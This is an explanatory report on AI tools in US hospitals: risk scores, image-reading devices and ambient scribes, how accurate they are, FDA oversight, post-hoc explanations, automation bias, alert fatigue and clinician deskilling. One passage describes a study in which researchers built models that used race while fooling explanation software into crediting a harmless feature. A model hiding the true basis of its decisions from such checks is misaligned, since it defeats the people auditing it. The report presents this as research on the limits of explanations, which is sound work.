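# AI systems in hospitals that are hard to interpret, predict or correct after deployment

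## What runs in hospitals and who controls it

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to predict which patients will get worse, to read scans, and to write notes and letters. Some of these tools use statistical methods that hospitals have had for decades, while others use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. A tool that passed its tests can behave differently in daily care, and the staff who work with it may be unable to explain the change or correct it themselves.

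A *deployed system* is an AI tool in routine use on patients, together with the software and workflow around it. The *developer* builds or sells the tool, and the *deployer* uses it. The deployer is usually a hospital, but it can also be an insurer that uses AI on claims or a public body that runs screening or risk-scoring programmes for a whole population. People scored by these population programmes may never meet anyone who has seen their score. Americans are warier of AI in insurance than in most medical tasks. In Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults, 46% wanted no AI in decisions on insurance claims, compared with 26% for the analysis of medical scans.

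### Three kinds of system

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a patient is to have or develop a condition. The model usually runs inside the hospital's electronic health record (EHR). One example is the Deterioration Index, which Epic Systems, the leading EHR vendor to US hospitals, released in 2017. It scores each inpatient from 0 to 100, with a higher score meaning a higher risk of a crisis on the ward. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2023, according to *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*.

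Image-reading devices take a scan and return measurements or suspected findings. In October 2026, AIRS Medical (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its SwiftSight Body Composition software. According to the company, the patient has an MRI scan lasting under five minutes, and the software then outlines and measures muscle and fat on the images, compares the results with those of people of the same age and sex, and reports percentile rankings.

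Tools that generate text are the newest arrivals, and the most common of them is the ambient scribe, which records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts the note. Rome Health, a health system in upstate New York, uses a scribe with the name Heidi. In TechTarget's *How health systems are winning over late adopters of AI scribes*, its chief medical information officer, Michael Attilio, recalled that the previous product had only switches such as "paragraphs or bullets", whereas Heidi accepts whatever instructions the hospital writes. He writes prompts and builds templates for colleagues who would rather not. (Attilio sits on the vendor's customer advisory board, so his enthusiasm needs some discounting. The point about written instructions doesn't depend on it.)

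*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed answers from 2,203 US hospitals to a 2025 survey and found that 81% used some form of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. The table lists some of the uses.

| Use | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Drafting notes from recorded visits | 73% |
| Predicting inpatients' risks | 70% |
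| Picking out high-risk outpatients | 59% |
| Helping to interpret images | 55% |
| Clinical decision support | 54% |
| Billing | 53% |
| Recommending treatments | 41% |
| Writing discharge summaries | 34% |
| Drafting requests for an insurer's prior approval | 30% |

Hospitals adopted text generation faster than they had planned. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reported that 31.5% of hospitals used it in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to within a year, which would have brought the total to about 56%.

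These numbers are all self-reported, usually by one person per hospital, and they vary considerably with the wording of the question. For 2024, the federal health IT office, ONC, counted 71% of hospitals with predictive AI in their EHR. TechTarget's *Does private equity ownership impact hospital AI adoption?* describes a different survey from the same year that put AI adoption at 34% of nonprofit hospitals. The 2025 figure for predictive AI in the EHR is 57%. The one-year drop from 71% more likely reflects a change in the questionnaire than hospitals switching their tools off. Hospital surveys also may not capture what individual doctors do. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), over 80% of 1,692 physicians said they used AI at work, and some of them may use tools that no hospital bought.

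Who can repair a tool depends partly on who supplied it, and suppliers differ by kind of tool. Richwine and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI had models from their EHR vendor. Of hospitals with generative AI, 85% had third-party tools. Of those that use AI on images, 73% got it only from sources other than their EHR vendor. About half of hospitals that use AI also reported tools they had developed themselves, though the survey's analysts suspect that most of these are commercial models with local changes, such as new prompts.

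### From patient data to a clinician's action

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes Stanford Hospital's use of the Deterioration Index, prediction software that took 31 clinical measures from each patient's record every 15 minutes. The hospital controls these inputs, since its staff can see the values and correct any that are wrong. Staff can also change the inputs unintentionally, for example by taking a measurement less often or recording it in a different field.

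The measures go into the model, an ordinal logistic regression. Roughly, it multiplies each measure by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score. Epic owns the weights. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, a 2021 study at Michigan Medicine, noted that Epic had not made the model's structure, parameters or training public. The 2023 study of the index added that Epic did not report how well the model worked by race, ethnicity, age or sex. A hospital can compare the scores with what happened to its own patients, as Stanford did for 6,232 patients before it relied on the index. If the scores had proved inaccurate, Stanford would have needed Epic to supply new weights.

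The hospital sets the alert threshold, which is the score above which the system notifies staff. Stanford chose 65. A lower threshold would catch more patients who are deteriorating but produce more false alarms, and *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* noted that nobody had established the best setting.

When a patient's score reached 65, an automated alert told the nurse and the physician to meet briefly and work through a checklist. The hospital designs this step as well, and other hospitals design it differently. In an eight-hospital system that monitors patients with wearable sensors, a technician looks at each alert first and dismisses about half because they need no action. The rest go to a nurse in a central unit, who contacts the ward or calls the emergency team. *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an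 8-Hospital Health System* also reports that managers and frontline nurses reviewed the thresholds together. The technician's screening saves ward staff work, but they may not find out if the technician dismisses an alert by mistake.

The last person involved is the clinician, who sees the alert and the patient and decides what to do. Clinicians can disregard an alert, but they normally can't change the threshold for the whole hospital, let alone the model. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the protocol for a study of the same index, divides the system into the model, the means of delivering its predictions, and the workflow that follows. This division is useful because a good model doesn't help if the workflow is bad, and because different people control the different parts.

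Control is divided differently for the other two kinds, imaging software and scribes. A radiologist can look at the same scan as the software and disagree with it, but the manufacturer controls the model and may need the FDA's permission to change it. With a scribe, the clinician can edit the draft and the hospital can rewrite the instructions. But another company often owns the underlying language model, and the scribe's developer may know little about how that company trained it.

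### Measures of accuracy

Judging a prediction requires an outcome label, the recorded diagnosis or event that counts as the right answer. For the Deterioration Index at Stanford, the label was a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, a cardiopulmonary arrest, or death in hospital. The first two are decisions by staff, so the label depends on what clinicians did as well as how ill the patient was.

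*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition. At Stanford's threshold of 65, sensitivity and PPV were both 20%. If 50 of 1,000 inpatients are going to deteriorate, the system flags 10 of them, misses the other 40, and raises 40 false alarms. Specificity is 910 out of 950, or about 96%, even though four in five alerts are false. In a place where only 10 patients in 1,000 deteriorate, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 44 alerts, 2 of them correct, and PPV would drop below 5%.

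AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random patient with the condition scores higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, a hospital can't use it to work out its alert burden.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, 80% of patients with a predicted risk of 0.8 go on to have the event (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*). A model can rank patients well and still overstate everyone's risk. A score is also not necessarily a percentage. Only about one in five of the Stanford patients who scored 65 or above on the Deterioration Index had an event, so a nurse who read "65" as a 65% chance would greatly overestimate the risk.

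### Why testing before release is not enough

People often say that hospital AI is a "black box" and leave it there. This runs together three difficulties, which can come apart.

Interpreting a system means explaining why it gave a particular output for a particular patient. This is difficult with the Deterioration Index largely because its weights are secret; anyone who had them could work out which measures raised a score. The National Early Warning Score, which the UK's Royal College of Physicians developed for the same purpose, avoids this problem because its formula is published. An accuracy test can establish that four in five alerts are false, but it doesn't help a nurse much in understanding a particular alert.

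Predicting a system means knowing how it will behave in a particular hospital, now and next year. A test before release can predict this only if future patients resemble the test patients, and Guan and colleagues argue that in practice they don't. In their hypothetical example, a model moves from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to one where 20% do, and may underestimate the risk there. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case, in which outside researchers found that the Epic Sepsis Model performed poorly when it was already in wide use.

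How easily a system can be corrected depends on who can repair it and how fast. A hospital that sees too many false alarms can raise the alert threshold, but it will then miss more patients. If the fault is in the model's weights, the hospital has to wait for the vendor to fix it. A test certifies one version of a tool and doesn't measure who can repair it or how quickly.

Nearly everyone recommends that hospitals keep checking AI systems after release. El Arab and colleagues examined 25 reviews of the subject and found much advice on monitoring, little agreement on what result should trigger a repair, and sparse evidence from systems in routine care. The reviews draw partly on the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of 25 independent reviews, but this overlap is less likely to explain the shortage of evidence from routine care.

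### Which tools the FDA regulates

In the United States, the FDA has authority only over software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes what falls outside that definition. The 21st Century Cures Act excludes software for a facility's administration, for healthy living without any link to disease, for keeping patient records, or for storing or displaying certain data. It also excludes some clinical decision support, meaning software that advises a professional, on several conditions, including that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice.

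That condition makes interpretability a legal matter as well as a clinical one. SwiftSight is plainly a device. A scribe that only drafts notes looks more like administration or record-keeping. A risk score with unpublished weights is harder to classify, because it's not obvious what a doctor would be reviewing. The Congressional Research Service says developers can find it hard to tell whether a product counts as a device. Other laws can still require disclosures about exempt software, and the European Union and the United Kingdom have their own device laws.

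The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Most of them read images. The FDA's radiology panel reviewed 1,094 of the 1,430 authorisations up to the end of 2025, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release about a peer-reviewed study by the company's founder. The FDA does not consider the list complete, and it shows which devices may be sold but not which ones hospitals use.

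Authorisation is also weaker evidence that a device helps patients than it may sound. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the developer shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device on the list up to December 2025. Only 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and 3 had results on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission. The search would miss unregistered, unpublished trials, but there would have to be a great many of them to change the overall result.

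The device rules are also designed for products that change little after review, so a developer generally needs a new submission for a significant change. Since 2022, however, the law has allowed the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

Generative AI is almost entirely outside this system. As of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses it, so the AI scribes used in 73% of US hospitals have no FDA marketing authorisation. In August the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate generative devices and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not even draft guidance, as Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out, and it does not commit the agency to any particular approach.

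## Whether clinicians can understand and check an output

US law exempts some advisory software from medical device rules if a professional can independently review the basis for its advice. Legal duties of human oversight similarly depend on clinicians noticing wrong outputs and overruling them. Researchers have tested whether physicians, radiologists and endoscopists can do this. Clinicians often do better with AI than without it, but they are bad at spotting its errors, and the explanations that developers attach to outputs have so far helped little.

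### Secrecy and complexity

Some systems are opaque because their owners keep the details secret. Epic's Deterioration Index, for example, uses a simple calculation, but Epic doesn't publish the weights. Companies can also keep their training data secret, and a hospital then can't judge whether its patients resemble those in the data.

Other systems would stay opaque even if the developer published everything. Many image-reading devices use deep neural networks, which pass the pixels of a scan through many layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable weights. No single weight stands for "fluid" or "fracture", and nobody can briefly explain how the weights combine. Babic, Gerke and colleagues noted in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved by then used models that people can't interpret.

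Publishing a model makes it easier to understand if the obstacle is secrecy, but not if the model is too complex to explain briefly. A hospital can ask a vendor for the formula behind a risk score, and the vendor can be legally required to disclose it, but neither step can produce a short explanation of a neural network if none exists. The distinction matters in negotiations because a vendor that calls its model too complex to explain may simply not want to publish it. Language models are usually both secret and complex, and the reasons they generate for their own answers raise separate problems.

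Developers often add a post-hoc explanation to complex models, an account of the output that a separate method produces after the prediction. Shapley values are common for risk scores, and saliency maps are common for scans.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee applied this idea to machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), calling the method SHAP. SHAP treats a patient's measurements, or features, as the team members, and the gap between that patient's predicted risk and the average prediction as the winnings.

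To find one feature's share, the software compares the model's prediction with and without that feature, repeats the comparison for every combination of the other features, and takes a weighted average:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the full set of $n$ features, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when the model is given only the features in $S$. The fraction gives equal weight to every possible order of revealing the features.

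In a hypothetical case, a model predicts deterioration from heart rate and blood pressure, and the patient has a fast heart rate and low blood pressure.

| What the model knows | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither measure | 4% |
| Fast heart rate only | 10% |
| Low blood pressure only | 14% |
| Both | 40% |

If the software reveals heart rate first, the predicted risk rises from 4% to 10%, a gain of 6 points. If it reveals heart rate second, the predicted risk rises from 14% to 40%, a gain of 26 points. The average gain is 16 points, which is the Shapley value for heart rate. For blood pressure, the gains are 10 and 30 points, so its Shapley value is 20. The two values add up to 36 points, the difference between the average prediction of 4% and this patient's 40%.

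A clinician would see "heart rate +16, blood pressure +20". The arithmetic is right, but the display is easy to misread. Separately, the two measures would add only 16 points in total. The other 20 points come from their combination, and the Shapley method splits those points evenly between the two measures, so the display doesn't show the combined effect. The values also don't predict the effects of treatment, so slowing the patient's heart would not necessarily lower the risk by 16 points.

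A more serious difficulty is that most models can't run with a feature missing, so the software has to fill in a value. Suppose a model uses only lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, and that high lactate and low blood pressure always occur together in the hospital's patients. The model's average predicted risk is 10%, and it predicts 30% for patients with high lactate. Some software fills gaps with values typical of patients who share the known features. Low blood pressure then implies high lactate, so either feature alone raises the prediction to 30%, and the display credits each with half of the 20-point increase. Most doctors would find this explanation plausible, although the model never uses blood pressure.

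Other explanation software fills gaps with values from random patients. This correctly gives blood pressure a score of zero, but it also feeds the model combinations of values that no real patient has. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this weakness in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. They built models that used race to decide on real records and a harmless feature to decide on inputs that looked artificial. Because the explanation software tested the models mostly on artificial inputs, it often identified the harmless feature as the basis for the decisions. This proves that an explanation can be wrong about the feature that mattered most, but it isn't evidence that medical vendors deceive anyone this way, because the researchers designed the models to deceive and used criminal-justice and credit data.

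Explanations have smaller errors in ordinary use. A model with 31 features has over two billion combinations of them, so for complex models the software usually estimates each feature's contribution from a sample of combinations. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, adds that post-hoc explanations can change after a small change in the input, and that different methods can contradict each other about the same prediction.

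### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of a scan that most affected the model's output. In the simplest version, the software runs the scan through the model to get a score, say 0.9 for pneumonia. It then calculates, for each pixel, how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and colours the pixel by the size of the change. A single map tends to be speckled, so SmoothGrad, a popular refinement, adds random noise to several copies of the scan and averages their maps. Grad-CAM, another common method, uses a late layer of the network and produces a coarser patch of colour.

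These maps show where the model was sensitive, but not what it responded to there. If the lower left lung is red on the map, the model may have responded to a cloudy area, the edge of the heart, a tube, or a texture that means nothing to a radiologist. The radiologist will probably assume it was the cloudy area.

A saliency map may not depend much on what the model learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of image models with random numbers. This erased what the models had learned, so their maps should have changed completely. With some methods the maps hardly changed, because they mostly traced the edges of objects. In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) ran this check and three others on eight methods with chest X-rays. Every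 method failed at least one check. Both results are several years old, but recent studies with clinicians still use SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM.

Moving a system to a new hospital can also make its explanations more or less reliable. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* tested SAIS, a system that rates surgeons' skill. Its developers trained it at the University of Southern California, then ran it at two other hospitals and compared how reliable its explanations were for surgeons who operated on prostate glands of different sizes. At the original hospital, the explanations were more reliable for one group (0.54 against 0.47, where higher is better). At the second hospital both groups scored 0.63, and at the third the other group scored higher (0.58 against 0.63). A hospital that relies on explanations would therefore have to validate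 them locally, as it does the predictions.

### Clinicians' decisions with explanations

Even an imperfect explanation would be useful if it helped clinicians to reject bad advice. Jabbour and colleagues ran the best-known test of this between April 2022 and January 2023, and published it in *JAMA* in 2023. They randomised 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

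Each clinician judged two cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with a model's predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

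Accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 percentage points of accuracy lost with the biased model. The 95% confidence interval is −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the recovery could be due to chance, though a modest benefit is also possible. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the AI would stop improving overall accuracy once about one in five predictions was biased if it gave no explanations, and about one in three if it did. Explanations might therefore raise overall accuracy somewhat without giving much protection against a bad model.

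Later studies have not found much more protection. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRIs. They were 82.5% accurate on their own and 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad map raised accuracy to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

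Written explanations are more persuasive, which can be harmful as well as helpful. *AI Consilium* (2026) recounts a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained a nontrivial number of errors. An explanation that only makes people more likely to agree will look helpful whenever the advice is right. This weakens the favourable result in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), because the researchers included only cases in which the advice was correct.

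Checkable evidence may work better than a rationale. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared two versions of a language model, one of which could use external tools in a way physicians could verify. Physicians distrusted correct output 37 times without the tools and 5 times with them. They trusted incorrect output 67 times without the tools and 49 times with them. The tools therefore reduced distrust of correct output much more than they reduced trust in incorrect output. The two versions may also have been right at different rates, which would explain some of the difference by changing how many chances physicians had to make each mistake.

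### The dispute over explanations

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that hospitals should not rely on explanations for decisions about individual patients. According to the paper, an explanation can show which part of the input influenced a model's output, but not what in that part mattered. Clinicians have to infer the rest, and they tend to assume the model used whatever makes medical sense. Explanations are also approximations, and nobody can measure their errors for an individual patient, so a doctor who doubts a prediction cannot rely on the explanation to check it. The paper favors rigorous testing of the system, inside and outside the hospital where it was built, and warns regulators against requiring explanations.

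Babic and colleagues reached a similar view the same year. They pointed out that a rule requiring explanations of black-box models in practice requires post-hoc explanations. They said these give clinicians "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

Neither argument rules out using explanations to audit and monitor systems, which Ghassemi has recommended, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. The biased model in the *JAMA* experiment illustrates why this use is more promising. A doctor looking at one X-ray might dismiss a highlighted bone, but an analyst who looked at several hundred X-rays and saw bones highlighted in most of the elderly patients would know something was wrong.

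Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept some of these concerns but defend explanations as a protection against losing control of AI, which they think clinical validation alone cannot prevent. Their argument has some merit, because validation measures average performance on past patients, while a clinician has to decide about a current patient who may be unusual. But there is little experimental evidence so far that explanations help clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones. For bedside decisions, the critics' case is stronger, at least against saliency maps. The case for explanations is more convincing when the users are developers and hospital analysts, and the critics largely agree.

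### Models interpretable by design

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by replacing black boxes with interpretable models where those work well enough. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that a post-hoc explanation must sometimes be wrong, since an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also disputed the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, claiming that the difference is often small or absent when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure.

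The standard example comes from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). In the 1990s, researchers built several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their death rate below that of other pneumonia patients. Using the rule to send them home would have endangered them. The researchers decided against using the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and they couldn't tell what else it had learned.

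Caruana and his co-authors used a generalised additive model instead. It gives each feature its own curve, reads a value off each curve for the patient, and adds the values, with a few extra terms for pairs of features. A doctor can see on a graph that asthma lowers the predicted risk, and the developer can remove that term. The model calculates its prediction from these curves, so the graph can't be wrong about what the model used, as a Shapley value can. On the pneumonia data, the model was about as accurate as the more complex methods they tried.

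This is a good argument for interpretable risk scores, but it has limits. Doctors spotted the asthma term because they already knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia. They might miss a misleading curve for a less familiar measure. People can also miss errors in a model that they understand. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), members of the public estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see the model's inner workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, possibly because they had too much information to take in. The argument is also weaker for scans, which don't consist of meaningful measurements. Some interpretable image models compare parts of a scan with stored examples, but Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for the data in patient records.

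Interpretable design seems most useful before release, when a developer or hospital committee has time to study every curve in the model. A nurse caring for a dozen patients doesn't have that time.

### Wrong advice and automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

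| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases in which the suggestion was wrong. These figures probably exaggerate the effect in a clinic, because no patient's health depended on the readings and a device that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would be much worse than those in clinical use. But a low error rate also gives people less reason to stay alert.

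AI can also mislead clinicians when it fails to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez also reviews, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. The result is still a concern for hospitals that use AI as a second check, because when the AI misses something, there is no prompt on the screen for clinicians to examine.

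The same weakness appears in trials with chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Some received ordinary chatbot advice on six cases, while the others received advice with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. All could choose whether to consult the chatbot. Those who received the erroneous advice reasoned less accurately, despite their training. Training may still have reduced the harm, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

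*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. The study found that participants were far more likely to make a correct decision when the AI's advice was correct, and that incorrect advice made them less accurate than having no AI. The review also reports that trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong outputs, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check.

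Checking advice requires some independent idea of the right answer, and in hard cases clinicians may not have one. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) analysed the decisions of 228 physicians in a randomised experiment on how to manage the circulation of patients with sepsis. The researchers selected complex cases because their model performed worse on them, so these were the cases where physicians most needed to correct the AI. Without AI, physicians chose the optimal treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47.1%).

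The over-reliance known as automation bias also occurs with human advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. But a hospital can question a colleague who keeps giving bad advice, and that colleague advises on fewer patients than software running in every ward.

Developers can try to limit the damage by withholding the predictions a model is least certain about. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduces the harm overall but increases false negatives, in which clinicians miss a condition the patient has. This fits the mammography result, since clinicians may take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

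### Alert fatigue

Clinicians can also dismiss warnings they should heed. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after seeing too many of them, especially false ones. The problem long predates current AI. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

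Overriding an alert is often the right decision. In the outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model that Sánchez describes, about 88% of alerts were false, so a doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right about 88% of the time but would have missed all the true ones. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received in the same patient encounter. Explaining each alert would do little about this, because it would give busy staff more to read.

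Alert fatigue and automation bias probably have a common source. People learn how a system usually behaves, then accept its output if it's usually right and dismiss it if it's usually wrong. Both habits save time, but they fail when the system departs from its usual behaviour, which is when a hospital wants human judgement. A hospital could therefore have both problems at once, with doctors who accept an AI scribe's notes without checking them and ignore sepsis alerts.

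### Where clinicians do better with AI

Hospitals can still have good reason to keep using these tools. The best evidence in their favour comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76), so the extra detection did not come with more missed cancers. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless tumours.

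Colonoscopy trials show the same pattern. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of colonoscopies when software marked possible polyps on the screen, compared with 40.4% without it. The gain was mostly in small adenomas. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in tasks like these because the doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes about as much thought as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results well.

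Results are less consistent for open-ended diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians complex cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues with a related result. Physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but they did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

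Trials that compare clinicians with and without AI can show that the AI helps, but not that clinicians catch its errors. Testing that requires comparing clinicians who use AI with the AI alone, and the clinicians often do no better. Written cases favor the AI in this comparison, though, because someone has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts.

Doctors may also behave better in real clinics than in experiments with planted errors. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 randomised trial in real care, looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier used to identify the notes written with the chatbot's help did little better than chance, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show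 what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who can check AI output today may become less able to do so after years of relying on it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported the first direct evidence of this from patient care. The study covered four Polish centres that began using polyp-detection software in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

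Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and it was still lower after they adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

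Lost skill may not fully explain the fall in detection. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists instead. They did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so both the patients and the pace of work may have changed. The detection rate with AI in that period was 25.3%, which is also below the 28.4% from before the centres began using the software. An earlier randomised trial had found that this software raises detection by about 20% in relative terms. If AI normally helps that much, a fall both with and without AI suggests that something besides lost skill contributed. Budzyń and colleagues instead think that doctors in earlier trials may have performed below their usual standard on days without AI, which would have made the software look better than it is.

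Two later studies found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They measured the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards. The evidence for the inexperienced doctors is thin, however, because some of them did very few colonoscopies in the last phase.

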